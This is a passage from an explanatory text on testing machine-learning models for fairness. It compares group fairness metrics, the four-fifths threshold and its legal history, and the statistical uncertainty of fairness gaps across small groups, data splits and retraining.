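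The between-group metrics look insensitive largely because their values are tiny. To calculate the between-group entropy index, the tester replaces each person's benefit with the average for that person's group. Among the 100 loan applicants from the first section, the average benefit is 0.93 for orange applicants, 0.80 for blue applicants and 0.88 overall. The index is 0.003, far below the limit of 0.1, even though the bank approves 60% of one group and 30% of the other.

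For the between-group entropy or Theil index to reach 0.1 with two groups of equal size, the bank's approval rate would have to be something like 45 percentage points above the repayment rate in one group and 45 points below it in the other. Hardly any real lender would fail a test with that threshold. Majumder and colleagues report medians between 0.001 and 0.004 for both indices on COMPAS, German Credit and the heart data.

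These values vary a lot relative to their size. For the plain model on COMPAS, the between-group entropy index varies more relative to its median than the statistical parity difference does, although the index is supposedly insensitive. The index has a median of 0.003 and an interquartile range of 0.003, while the statistical parity difference has a median of −0.281 and an interquartile range of 0.053, about a fifth of the median's size.

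Changing a metric's formula can also change whether the same decisions are rated as fair. In the loan example, twice the square root of the between-group index is 0.105, which is just outside the fair range. The textbook coefficient of variation, which is the square root of twice the index, is 0.074, which is inside the range.

### Before and after mitigation

If all the metrics measured the same thing, a successful mitigation method would improve all of them. Majumder and colleagues counted how many of the 26 prediction metrics moved towards their ideal value after each method was applied, and how many moved away.

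| Dataset | Reweighing: towards / away / unchanged | Meta Fair Classifier: towards / away / unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 / 13 / 0 | 11 / 15 / 0 |
| COMPAS | 15 / 7 / 4 | 16 / 6 / 4 |
| Heart data | 17 / 5 / 4 | 17 / 7 / 1 |
| German Credit | 19 / 6 / 1 | 19 / 7 / 0 |
| Bank Marketing | 16 / 6 / 4 | 15 / 7 / 4 |
| Titanic | 11 / 15 / 0 | 17 / 9 / 0 |
| School data | 15 / 7 / 4 | 12 / 10 / 4 |

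The table's caption and the text define the labels "towards" and "away" in opposite ways. The caption must be right, because on German Credit most of the printed medians move towards their ideal values after reweighing. The counts for the heart data under the Meta Fair Classifier add up to 25 instead of 26.

Overall, reweighing moved 106 of the 182 values towards the ideal and 59 away from it. These totals count a change of 0.001 the same as a change of 0.3. They also count each metric separately, so the group fairness cluster counts eight times and the differential fairness cluster twice, although the purpose of clustering was to avoid counting similar metrics repeatedly.

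German Credit has the best score in the table, but judging by the medians, the methods achieved it by approving nearly every applicant. The plain logistic regression already approved about 92% of applicants, and the figure was about 96% after reweighing. The median printed for the Meta Fair Classifier is 1.001, which is impossible for a share but suggests that it approved nearly everyone. If a lender approves every applicant, selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are equal across groups by definition. Most metrics in the large cluster then give perfect scores even though the model no longer distinguishes good risks from bad ones.

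The false omission rate difference moved the other way under reweighing, from 0 to −0.503. This gap is mostly noise, because each test set has 200 people and a model that approves 96% of them refuses only about nine. Still, a tester who reported only the group fairness cluster would miss that the model now refuses almost nobody.

### Whether the groupings carry over

Majumder and colleagues clustered results from logistic regression and one other type of classifier, and acknowledge that different models might give different clusters. Anahideh, Nezami and Asudeh (2021), in *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations*, tested this with five types of model on COMPAS, Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing.

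The study varied the training data to produce many models that differ in fairness. Each training set combined good and bad outcomes from both groups in random proportions. For every dataset and type of model, the study trained 1,000 classifiers, discarded any with accuracy below 50%, and calculated the correlations among 16 group metrics. It repeated this 30 times and averaged the correlations. The clustering program picks a metric at random and groups it with every metric whose correlation with it reaches a threshold, then does the same with the remaining metrics. It repeats the process several times and keeps the result with the fewest clusters.

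The correlations between metrics depended on the dataset and the type of model. They were generally weaker for neural networks than for the other models, so more metrics were needed to represent the full set for a neural network. A list of representative metrics chosen for a logistic regression may therefore be too short for a more flexible model, even on the same data.

Anahideh and colleagues also used a mitigation method to reduce one metric at a time and measured how the others changed. On German Credit, reducing the gap in equalized odds made predictive parity worse. The correlation between the two was 0.02, so placing them in separate clusters was correct.

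Their method keeps the sign of the correlation, which avoids the mistake of grouping negatively correlated metrics together but introduces another. They report a strong negative correlation between the equal opportunity difference and the false negative rate difference, and conclude that reducing the first will make the second worse. That is impossible because the two differences always have the same size and opposite signs, so bringing one closer to zero does the same to the other.

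The tester can avoid both errors by calculating each metric's distance from its ideal value, then correlating these distances and keeping the sign of the correlation. Duplicates such as these two gaps would have a correlation of 1, and two metrics would have a negative correlation if one can improve only when the other gets worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, used distances of this kind, though for only three metrics. They applied eight mitigation methods to 32 tasks built from five datasets and four types of model. For each of the 256 combinations of method and task, they averaged 20 runs and recorded how much the method changed the absolute statistical parity, equal opportunity and average odds differences. The three changes were positively correlated, so a method that narrowed one gap tended to narrow the others.

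These metrics agree partly because of how they are calculated. The average odds difference includes the gap in true positive rates, and if two groups had the same base rate, the statistical parity difference would be a weighted average of that gap and the gap in false positive rates. All three metrics also belong to the large group fairness cluster. The study supports treating them as related when comparing mitigation methods, but it can't show whether precision would improve as well. Unequal base rates make a conflict with precision likely.

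Metrics that compare individuals are harder to replace with group metrics. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a 2026 study of software that suggests films or products, used Kendall's τ to test whether individual and group metrics rank models in the same order. Without ties, τ is the share of model pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The study treated rankings as equivalent when τ was above 0.9, which means at least 95% of pairs were in the same order. No individual metric consistently reached that level with any group metric. The closest pair of metrics had τ values between 0.71 and 0.79, perhaps because both formulas divide by an average.

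Estimates of the same metric can also disagree. When a model predicts a quantity, such as income, there is no confusion matrix to count, so fairness metrics have to be estimated. One approach trains a classifier to estimate how much more likely a given prediction is in one group than in the other. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (2025) compares different estimators of the same metrics on data about law students, crime and insurance. For the counterpart of statistical parity, the Kendall correlations between two of the estimators were 0.25, −0.08 and −0.01 on the three datasets. For the counterpart of calibration, the correlations between another pair were −0.32, −0.38 and −0.04. Changing the estimator could therefore reverse a ranking of models even if the definition of fairness stays the same.

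### The Fairness Disagreement Index

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes the Fairness Disagreement Index, a single number for how much metrics disagree. Its four-step calculation starts from a table with a row for each group and a column for each measure, such as accuracy or the false positive rate.

1. Rescale each column so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1.
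2. For each pair of columns, average the absolute differences between the rescaled values. This is the value disagreement, *D*.
3. Rank the groups in each column, and for each pair of columns average the absolute differences between the ranks. This is the rank disagreement, *R*.
4. Calculate α*D* + (1 − α)*R* for each pair and average the results over all pairs.

Alsayed sets α to 0.5, which weights both parts equally, and leaves other values for later work. An index of 0 means complete agreement, and he describes values above 1 as substantial disagreement.

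Alsayed tested the index on face verification, where a model decides whether two photographs show the same person. The photographs came from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection without demographic labels, so he grouped people by the first letter of their names: A–F, G–L, M–R and S–Z. With FaceNet, the index fell from 1.14 to 1.10 as the decision threshold rose from 0.20 to 0.28. With ArcFace, it was between 0.99 and 1.05. He concludes that disagreement is a basic property of evaluation with several metrics.

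His own example raises doubts about that conclusion.

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Every column puts the groups in the same order, with A treated best and D worst. But high accuracy is good and high error rates are bad, and the formula has no step that aligns the two. The formula gives an index of about 0.91 for this table. If we replace accuracy with the error rate, so that a high value is bad in every column, the index falls to 0.02. Alsayed may have aligned the directions in his code without saying so. If he didn't, much of the reported disagreement comes from comparing accuracy with errors.

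The table also contains impossible values. A group's overall error rate is a weighted average of its false positive and false negative rates, so group A's error rate must lie between 3% and 5%. But its accuracy of 0.90 implies an error rate of 10%. The other three groups have the same problem.

Grouping people by their initials is acceptable for studying how metrics behave, but it can't show how often metrics disagree about real demographic groups. Alsayed notes that the results also need confidence intervals, which matters here because differences between alphabetical groups may be largely due to chance.

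The index has a more basic limit when there are only two groups to compare, one privileged and one unprivileged. Rescaling then turns every column into a 0 and a 1. Any pair of measures scores 0 if the same group has the higher value in both and 1 otherwise, so the index is just the share of pairs that rank the two groups differently. It would stay the same if every gap between the groups shrank to a thousandth of its size, even though all the gaps would then be well inside their fair ranges.

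## Turning a number into a verdict of fair or unfair

Under the fair ranges from the previous section, −0.1 to 0.1 for a difference and 0.8 to 1.2 for a ratio, the same decisions can count as fair on one metric and unfair on the other. For the plain logistic regression on German Credit, the preprint of *Fair Enough* reports a median statistical parity difference of −0.164, which is unfair, and a median disparate impact ratio of 0.836, which is fair.

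The two medians together give a rough estimate of the privileged group's selection rate: difference ÷ (ratio − 1) = −0.164 ÷ −0.164 = 1.00. If both medians describe a typical test set, the model approved every man and about 84% of the women, as the faulty sex codes define them. This fits the median selection rate of 0.945 for all applicants. The model therefore passes the ratio test even though it refused only women.

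### Whether the ranges come from AIF360

*Fair Enough* attributes both ranges to AIF360, but the toolkit's documentation supports only part of this. In a tutorial on medical survey data, its developers want 1 − min(ratio, 1/ratio) to be below 0.2. That accepts ratios between 0.8 and 1.25, so the upper limit is 1.25 rather than 1.2. For differences, they specify only a value close to 0. Bellamy and colleagues describe a web demonstration whose charts mark the fair range in colour, but the main text of their paper gives no numbers for it.

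Other products' limits differ in the same way. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* treats ratios below 0.8 or above 1.25 as biased. The documentation for the Holistic AI toolkit lists a "fair area" of 0.8 to 1.2 for the ratio and −0.1 to 0.1 for the difference. A test report should therefore state its limits rather than refer to a toolkit's default.

The choice between 1.2 and 1.25 as the upper limit matters when it is unclear which group is privileged. Suppose a bank approves 41% of one group and 50% of the other. The ratio is 0.82 or 1.22, depending on which rate is divided by the other. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, 0.82 passes and 1.22 fails, although the decisions are identical. With a range of 0.8 to 1.25, the verdict is the same either way, because 1.25 is 1/0.8.

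### When the difference and the ratio conflict

Call the higher of two selection rates *h* and the lower one *l*. The difference rule finds unfairness when *h* − *l* is above 0.1. The ratio rule, with limits of 0.8 and 1.25, finds it when *l*/*h* is below 0.8, which is the same as

*h* − *l* > 0.2 × *h*

So the ratio rule also limits the gap, but its limit grows with the higher rate. The two limits are equal when *h* is 0.5.

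| Higher selection rate | Largest gap under the difference rule | Largest gap under the ratio rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | Ratio |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Ratio |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.16 | Difference |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Difference |

(With an upper limit of 1.2 and a higher rate in the unprivileged group, the rules agree at *h* = 0.6 instead.)

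The difference rule can miss large disparities when selection rates are low. If an employer hires 9% of one group and nobody from the other, the difference is only 0.09, which is within the range the rule counts as fair.

In AIF360's medical tutorial, a model meets the limit on the difference between two groups' selection rates but not the limit based on their ratio. The model predicts which people will need a lot of care, so that nurses can offer them extra support, and the privileged group is white, non-Hispanic people. After reweighing, the logistic regression has a statistical parity difference of −0.087 on the test data, inside the ±0.1 range. But 1 − min(ratio, 1/ratio) is 0.248, above the tutorial's limit of 0.2. These figures imply that the model selects about 35% of the privileged group and 26% of everyone else.

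The ratio rule is the lenient one at high selection rates, as in the German Credit example. A tester can catch such cases by also calculating the ratio of refusal rates. If a bank approves 95% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.95, but the second group's refusal rate is twice the first's. The difference between the two groups' rates is the same size for approvals and refusals, with the opposite sign.

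Numerical limits would change some of Verma and Rubin's verdicts. In their study, the model failed statistical parity with selection rates of 0.81 for men and 0.75 for women, but the difference of −0.06 and the ratio of 0.93 are both within the default ranges. Balance for the negative class also failed in their study but would pass, with a difference of −0.09 and a ratio of 0.85. The false positive rates of 0.70 and 0.55 would still fail, with a difference of −0.15 and a ratio of 0.79. The verdict on equalized odds would depend on how the tester combines its two gaps, because their average of −0.075 passes but the larger gap of −0.15 fails.

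### Signs

AIF360 keeps the sign of a difference, so a negative statistical parity difference means that the unprivileged group has the lower selection rate. The sign is useful to someone investigating the cause, but it can hide unfairness when a metric averages several gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In *Fair Enough*, the median gaps for the heart data after reweighing are +0.13 in true positive rates and −0.13 in false positive rates. The median average odds difference is −0.06, which counts as fair. Averaging the absolute values instead gives a median of 0.106, which counts as unfair.

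Documentation is not always reliable about which group a score favors. IBM's *Watson OpenScale fairness metrics* describes the statistical parity difference as comparing a monitored group with a reference group, and says that values under 0 mean higher benefits for the monitored group, which is the opposite of AIF360's convention.

KServe's *Bias Detection on an InferenceService using AIF360*, a guide for people who run models as online services, has a similar problem. It tests a German Credit model for bias by age and gets a ratio of 0.52 and a difference of −0.48. The guide defines the ratio as the privileged group's rate divided by the unprivileged group's, but under AIF360's convention for the difference, the results fit only the reverse. The figures also rest on little data. The model refused 12 of 179 applicants, which matches the reported ratio and difference only if it approved all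 154 older applicants and 13 of the 25 younger ones. The guide sensibly treats the result as a hint of bias to investigate further.

### Reference groups and more than two groups

With three or more groups, the tester also has to choose what to compare each group with. Suppose a bank approves 60% of 200 applicants in group A, 50% of 80 in group B, and 80% of 20 in group C. Whether its treatment of group B counts as fair depends on the comparison.

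| Comparison | Ratio | Verdict at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| B with the group that has the highest rate (C) | 0.50/0.80 = 0.63 | Unfair |
| B with the largest group (A) | 0.50/0.60 = 0.83 | Fair |
| B with everybody else (A and C) | 0.50/0.62 = 0.81 | Fair |
| Both minorities together (B and C) with A | 0.56/0.60 = 0.93 | Fair |

Software uses all of these conventions. AIF360 lets the user name any group as the privileged one. MathWorks' *Explore fairness metrics for credit scoring model*, an example for the MATLAB programming language, uses the largest group as the reference, such as home owners or people aged 45 to 59. Oracle's Guardian AI by default compares each subgroup with everyone else, as a difference. FairGround by default merges people into a majority and a minority, which produces the last row of the table.

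Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* defines the demographic parity difference as the highest selection rate minus the lowest, and the ratio as the lowest divided by the highest, so neither needs a reference group. For this bank, the difference is 0.30 and the ratio is 0.63. These measures are a good default for screening because they don't hide a badly treated group in an average. However, a very small group can determine the result, as the 20 people in group C do here.

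Dividing the groups more finely also widens the gap between the highest and lowest rates or leaves it unchanged. If group B is split into men with a 55% approval rate and women with a 45% rate, the lowest rate falls from 50% to 45%. A limit that suits two groups will therefore be harder to meet with ten, and two models' scores are comparable only if the testers used the same groups.

### Where the 0.8 comes from

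The lower limit of 0.8 comes from American employment regulation. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to guidance that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission issued in 1972. They found no official reason for the number. One account of the drafting describes two compromises. The drafters wanted a statistical test, but the staff who would enforce the guidance couldn't be expected to run one. Some drafters also preferred a limit of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%.

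The rule entered the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year at the time and had to decide which to pursue. In 1979, the agencies described the rule as a way of keeping attention on serious discrepancies and "not intended as a legal definition".

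According to Watkins and Chen, a person bringing a legal claim of disparate impact has to choose a relevant population for comparison, show a disparity with a suitable statistical test, and link it causally to a particular policy. For firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, the parties might dispute whether to compare them with the people of Brooklyn or of all New York City. The employer can then defend the policy as a business necessity. Courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and in a 2021 case a federal court held that satisfying the rule was not a sufficient defence. The federal regulations on fair lending don't mention the rule in this context, so it has no special authority for judging a model trained on the German Credit dataset.

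### How toolkits changed the rule

According to Watkins and Chen, computer scientists turned this screening aid into a definition, starting with a 2015 paper by Feldman and colleagues. That paper defines a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 times the majority's. The definition drops the agencies' discretion and the restriction to employment. It also compares groups with the majority instead of with the group that has the highest rate, which can change the result. In the example above, the original rule flags group A because its selection rate is only 0.75 times group C's, but a test that always divides by the majority's rate cannot flag A, because A is the majority.

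Watkins and Chen found that six of seven fairness tools suggested the 80% threshold as of February 2022. The documentation of Audit-AI, a tool for testing hiring models, called this threshold a legal requirement. Aequitas also applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other metrics, such as false positive rates, and gave audits a "pass" on that basis. Only Fairlearn suggested no threshold, and Watkins and Chen mention a data scientist who looked for one there, found none, and took 80% from AIF360 instead.

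Fiddler, which makes software for monitoring models, calls disparate impact "the only legal metric available" in its documentation. Fairlearn's maintainers, Weerts and colleagues, cite an earlier version of Watkins and Chen's paper as a reason to keep legal terms out of their documentation, but Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* still notes that people sometimes call demographic parity "disparate impact".

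Watkins and Chen worry that a firm could adjust its predictions until the ratio passes 0.8 and then claim compliance without fixing the cause of the disparity. They admit that they have no data on whether toolkits have had such effects, and that it is hard to show that Feldman and colleagues' paper caused the threshold to spread. Feldman and colleagues said they used the legal number only for convenience of notation. The case against the name and the "pass" grades doesn't depend on data about toolkits' effects, because both imply a legal conclusion that a ratio of two rates can't support.

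To fix this, they propose dividing each group's selection rate by the highest one and reporting the smallest result, which for two groups is equivalent to using a symmetric range. The paper gives the upper limit of the symmetric range as 1/(1 − 0.8), which is 5, but it should be 1/0.8 = 1.25. It also states that exchanging the favourable and unfavourable outcomes turns the ratio into its reciprocal, but exchanging the groups does that. In the first loan example, the ratio of approval rates is 0.50, but the ratio of refusal rates is 1.75, not 2.

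In April 2025, after Watkins and Chen wrote, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order cannot repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact and lets workers sue employers themselves. States also have their own laws. No value of the ratio can settle the legal question, so a tester who needs a legal answer should ask a lawyer about the current rules for the industry and state.

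### The case for a simple threshold

The four-fifths rule helped agencies that had more cases than staff, and a company with hundreds of models has a similar problem. Anyone can calculate the ratio and check the result, and a fixed limit stops a team from deciding model by model that its gap is minor. Verma and Rubin instead reached their verdicts case by case, so readers can only guess how large a gap they would accept.

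A threshold also applies to the size of a gap, which a significance test does not measure. With a million applicants in each group, approval rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, although few people would make this gap their first concern. With 20 applicants in each group, a large gap may not be significant. A threshold identifies the gaps that matter most if they are real, and a confidence interval helps show whether they are.

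These arguments support using a threshold to decide which models to investigate first, but not treating a model as fair because it passed. In California's original design, a pass ended the inquiry because the staff then had no reason to run a significance test. The drafters chose this because statistical work was scarce, whereas a toolkit user can run both the threshold check and the significance test in a few seconds.

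### Setting a limit before the test

*AI Fairness* (Mahoney, Varshney and Hind, 2020), a guide to AIF360, advises organizations to define acceptable thresholds for both accuracy and bias. A team should write down the metric, the groups, the reference group, the formula and the limit before it runs the model on the test data. A team that has already seen −0.164 and 0.836 can pick the rule that gives the verdict it wants.

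A limit is easier to defend if it is based on numbers of people. Suppose the bank in the first loan example expects 4,000 blue applicants a year. Each percentage point in the gap then means 40 approvals. If the managers want an explanation for any shortfall above 200 approvals, the limit on the difference is 0.05. They may also think that a blue applicant's chance of approval should be at least 90% of an orange applicant's, which sets a limit of 0.9 on the ratio. Using both limits covers low and high selection rates, and the bank can add a limit on the ratio of refusals if it approves nearly everyone.

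The team should next check whether a perfect model would pass these limits. This check needs only the base rates, so the team can do it before training a model. The perfect model in the first loan example, with a difference of −0.17 and a ratio of 0.75, would fail both limits. The bank may still want equal selection rates, for example because it believes past discrimination affected who could repay. If it doesn't want them, it has chosen the wrong metric and should limit the gap in true positive rates instead. The plan also needs a minimum accuracy, since a model that approves everybody passes every limit on selection rates.

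A single limit puts models with ratios of 0.799 and 0.801 in different categories. The Mortgage Fairness Monitor, a commercial product in Watkins and Chen's survey, uses three bands instead: below 80%, from 80% to 90%, and above 90%. The bank could use similar bands to stop a release, require an investigation, or let the model go ahead. Whatever the bands, the plan should name who decides and what evidence would justify releasing a model with a large gap.

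Mahoney and colleagues recommend checking as many metrics as are relevant. More metrics give a fuller picture, but they also give a team more chances to find one that passes. The team should specify in its plan which metric determines the verdict and use the others to inform the investigation.

The team should report each group's selection rate and size along with the verdict, so that readers can apply a different limit. It should also state whether a slightly stricter or looser limit would change the verdict, a question that *Fair Enough* leaves to future work for its own ranges. If the team has a good reason to change the limit after seeing the results, it should report the verdict under both the old and new limits.

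## How data splits, small groups and preprocessing change the result

A limit on a fairness gap is useful only if another test of the same model would give a similar gap, and often it wouldn't. A new test set, a second training run or a different way of grouping people can each change a fairness metric by more than the width of the range that counts as fair.

### A gap of −0.06 among 200 applicants

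Testers often set aside a fifth of German Credit's 1,000 rows as test data. *Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) lists the dataset as 69% male and 31% female, so a typical test set has 138 men and 62 women, as the faulty codes define them. If a model approves 81% of the men and 75% of the women, the selection rates Verma and Rubin reported, the statistical parity difference is −0.06, inside the usual range of ±0.1.

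Another 200 applicants from the same population would give somewhat different rates. The standard error measures how far such a difference typically strays by chance:

standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the group sizes, so the standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19/138 + 0.75 × 0.25/62) = 0.064. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.19 to 0.07. If testers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the real gap.

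The test result is therefore consistent with a model that strongly favours men, treats the groups alike or slightly favours women. The disparate impact ratio is 0.93, but its interval runs from about 0.79 to 1.09, so the real ratio could be above or below 0.8.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group, women. Doubling the number of men would narrow the interval for the difference by only 7%, while doubling the number of women would narrow it by 20%. With the same proportions and rates, the tester would need about 880 applicants to distinguish a gap of −0.06 from zero and about 2,000 to show that it lies within ±0.1, but the whole dataset has 1,000.

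### Why some metrics vary more than others

The selection rate uses everyone in a group, but other rates use only some of them. The German Credit results in the preprint of *Fair Enough* show how much this matters. They come from 25 test sets of 200 people, with a new logistic regression trained for each.

| Difference between groups | People its rates count, out of 200 | Median | Interquartile range |
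|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | All 200 | −0.164 | 0.122 |
| True positive rate | About 140 good risks | −0.077 | 0.092 |
| False discovery rate | About 189 approved applicants | 0.059 | 0.135 |
| False positive rate | About 60 bad risks | −0.300 | 0.233 |
| False omission rate | About 11 refused applicants | 0 | 0.500 |

The model approved 94.5% of applicants, so it refused about 11 of the 200, and the gap in selection rates implies that about ten of those refused were women. The men's false omission rate (the share of good risks among those refused) may therefore depend on one man. It would be 100% if he would have repaid and 0% if he would not. If the model refuses no men, the rate is zero divided by zero, and the software must omit the result or substitute a number. A tester who ran a single split could have reported almost any value for this metric.

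The true positive rate difference varies less than the selection rate difference, although it is calculated from fewer people. This is because the model approves nearly all good risks, and a rate close to 100% cannot vary much.

### Groups too small to test

The standard error formula works well for large groups but can fail badly for small ones. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example from the Adult census data, where one test set contained two girls under 18 whose race was recorded as "Other". The model evidently predicted a low income for both, so their selection rate and its estimated error were both 0. The formula then gives an interval of −0.204 to −0.192 for the gap between these girls and everyone else, which is far too narrow for a group of two.

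Fairlearn and other toolkits offer bootstrap intervals. The program draws people at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates the metric. It does this many times and reports the middle 95% of the values. The bootstrap fails for the same two girls, because every redrawn pair has the same two predictions.

For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method instead. It starts by treating every selection rate as equally likely, then updates this with the observed counts. The program then draws many plausible pairs of rates and takes the middle 95% of their differences.

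| Group in Adult | People | Formula | Bootstrap | Bayesian method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race "Other" | 2 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.204 to −0.192 | −0.190 to 0.488 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −0.271 to 0.041 | −0.203 to 0.073 | −0.176 to 0.176 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −0.182 to −0.123 | −0.178 to −0.118 | −0.174 to −0.115 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −0.130 to −0.097 | −0.130 to −0.098 | −0.127 to −0.097 |

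Ferrara and colleagues recommend the formula only when both the group and everyone outside it include at least 30 approved and 30 refused people. The loan illustration has only about 16 refused women and 26 refused men, but its Bayesian interval, about −0.19 to 0.06, is almost the same as the formula's. With very few people, the starting assumption matters more than the data. When the researchers based that assumption on the training data, the interval for the two girls shrank to as little as −0.195 to 0.000.

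Some groups are too small for any method to find a significant difference. If a lender refuses 30% of applicants overall, it must refuse at least six people in a group of ten before the difference is significant at the 5% level. If it refuses half of applicants overall, it must refuse at least nine of the ten. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused.

Ferrara and colleagues compared their significance test with a fixed limit of ±0.1 on 20 random splits of each dataset. For one small group in COMPAS, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half the splits, depending on who was in the test set, while the significance test found none in any split. A test on so few people rarely finds anything, so this consistency is not very impressive. In a large Adult group, by contrast, the gap stayed within ±0.1 but was significant.

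Testing many groups can also produce false positives. Race, age and sex together divide the COMPAS defendants into 34 non-empty groups. At the 5% level, one or two of these would show a significant difference by chance even if the model treated everyone alike. Ferrara and colleagues test each group at the same level, without correcting for the number of tests.

### Why the largest gap is too large

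Fairlearn's demographic parity difference is the gap between the highest and lowest group selection rates. If each group's rate contains random error, the highest is probably too high and the lowest too low, so the gap tends to be too large.

Suppose a bank has ten groups of 50 applicants and its model would approve 80% of each group in the long run. Each group's observed approval rate has a standard error of 0.057, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates averages about 0.17. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is typically about 0.80, which is the threshold in the four-fifths rule. With 100 groups of 50, the average gap rises to about 0.28, although the real gap is still zero.

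*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarizing differences among many groups, including the largest gap, the largest ratio and the variance. All six overstated the real differences in the paper's simulations. A team that compares a model's gaps across 40 language groups and 15 age groups could therefore conclude that language is the bigger problem when the real differences are the same.

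The variance has a simple correction, because the size of its error is known:

expected observed variance = real variance + average squared standard error

Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance removes the bias, and Lum and colleagues set any negative result to zero. The corrected estimate still fails if the tester applies an ordinary bootstrap to it, because resampling people adds a second source of random error. Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" version subtracts the error from both sources.

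They tested the three versions on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups, repeating each scenario 1,000 times. A 95% interval should contain the true variance about 95% of the time.

| Scenario | No correction | One correction | Two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real differences, equal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| No real differences, unequal group sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Real differences, equal group sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
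| Real differences, unequal group sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The correction also changed a conclusion on Adult. Lum and colleagues trained a model that was 87.3% accurate and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. The uncorrected intervals for both race and age excluded zero, so the differences looked real, but both intervals included zero after the double correction.

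The corrected variance measures the overall spread, so it can be small even when the model treats one group out of 40 badly, and it doesn't identify that group. The correction also doesn't help with groups of one person, which Lum and colleagues found in Adult when they combined race with ten-year age bands. One person's rate is always 0 or 1, so the estimated standard error is zero and the correction subtracts nothing.

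A permutation test is an easier check for the largest gap in selection rates. The tester shuffles the group labels among the applicants, recalculates the largest gap and repeats this a few thousand times. If shuffled labels often produce a gap as large as the observed one, the observed gap is weak evidence of unfairness. For models that predict quantities, *Wasserstein Projection Distance for Fairness Testing of Regression Models* (Li, Park and Dao Duc, 2026) proposes a test based on how far the data would have to move before the model counted as fair. In the paper's simulations, this test raised fewer false alarms than permutation tests.

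### Training the same model again

Training also adds randomness, especially for neural networks. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trained a small network 50 times to predict income from US census data, using the same training and test sets each time. The gap between men and women, measured as the average of the absolute differences in true and false positive rates, varied widely between runs. The F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, hardly changed.

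A network starts from random weights and sees the training examples in a random order. Ganesh and colleagues varied one of these while holding the other fixed. Fairness varied as much when only the order changed as when both did, but most of this variation disappeared when only the starting weights changed. They explain that the most recent examples strongly influence the model, and that its predictions are least stable for under-represented groups.

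The gap also changed from one pass through the data to the next within a single training run. The researchers therefore suggest measuring it after many of the later passes, which takes less computation than training dozens of models. But the same instability makes the gap easy to manipulate. They could widen or narrow it, with little effect on overall accuracy, by choosing the order of the examples in one final pass.

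Recording the random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, doesn't guarantee an identical result. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) describes an experiment in which fairness measures varied by up to 12.6% across repeated runs of the same training procedure with the same software seed.

Whether a report should include this variation depends on its claim. A bank that will use one trained model needs an interval for that model, and that interval depends on the people in the test set. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an audit of methods for correcting early warning systems, takes this approach, holding each method's learned settings fixed and calculating 216 intervals from 5,000 bootstrap samples each. It also highlights a group of only 42 people of unknown gender, for whom the uncertainty matters most. A researcher who recommends a training method,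 or a bank that retrains its model every month, also needs to know how much the gap varies between trained models.

### 61,440 ways to build a model

Developers make many choices that seem unrelated to fairness, such as whether to group ages into bands. A multiverse analysis, a method from psychology, tries every combination of these choices and reports all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) applies this method to a model that predicts whether low-income Americans have public health insurance.

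They varied nine decisions:

- which of race and sex to leave out of the inputs
- which racial groups to drop from the training data
- whether to rescale numerical columns
- how to divide age into bands
- how to divide income into bands
- how to turn categories into numbers
- which of four types of model to train
- whether the training and test sets should have matching shares of each outcome, each race, both or neither
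- where to set the cut-off for the final prediction

The options give 61,440 combinations. For each one, Simson and colleagues calculated Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two racial groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. The results covered the whole possible range from 0 to 1. Many models with similar F1 scores had very different fairness scores.

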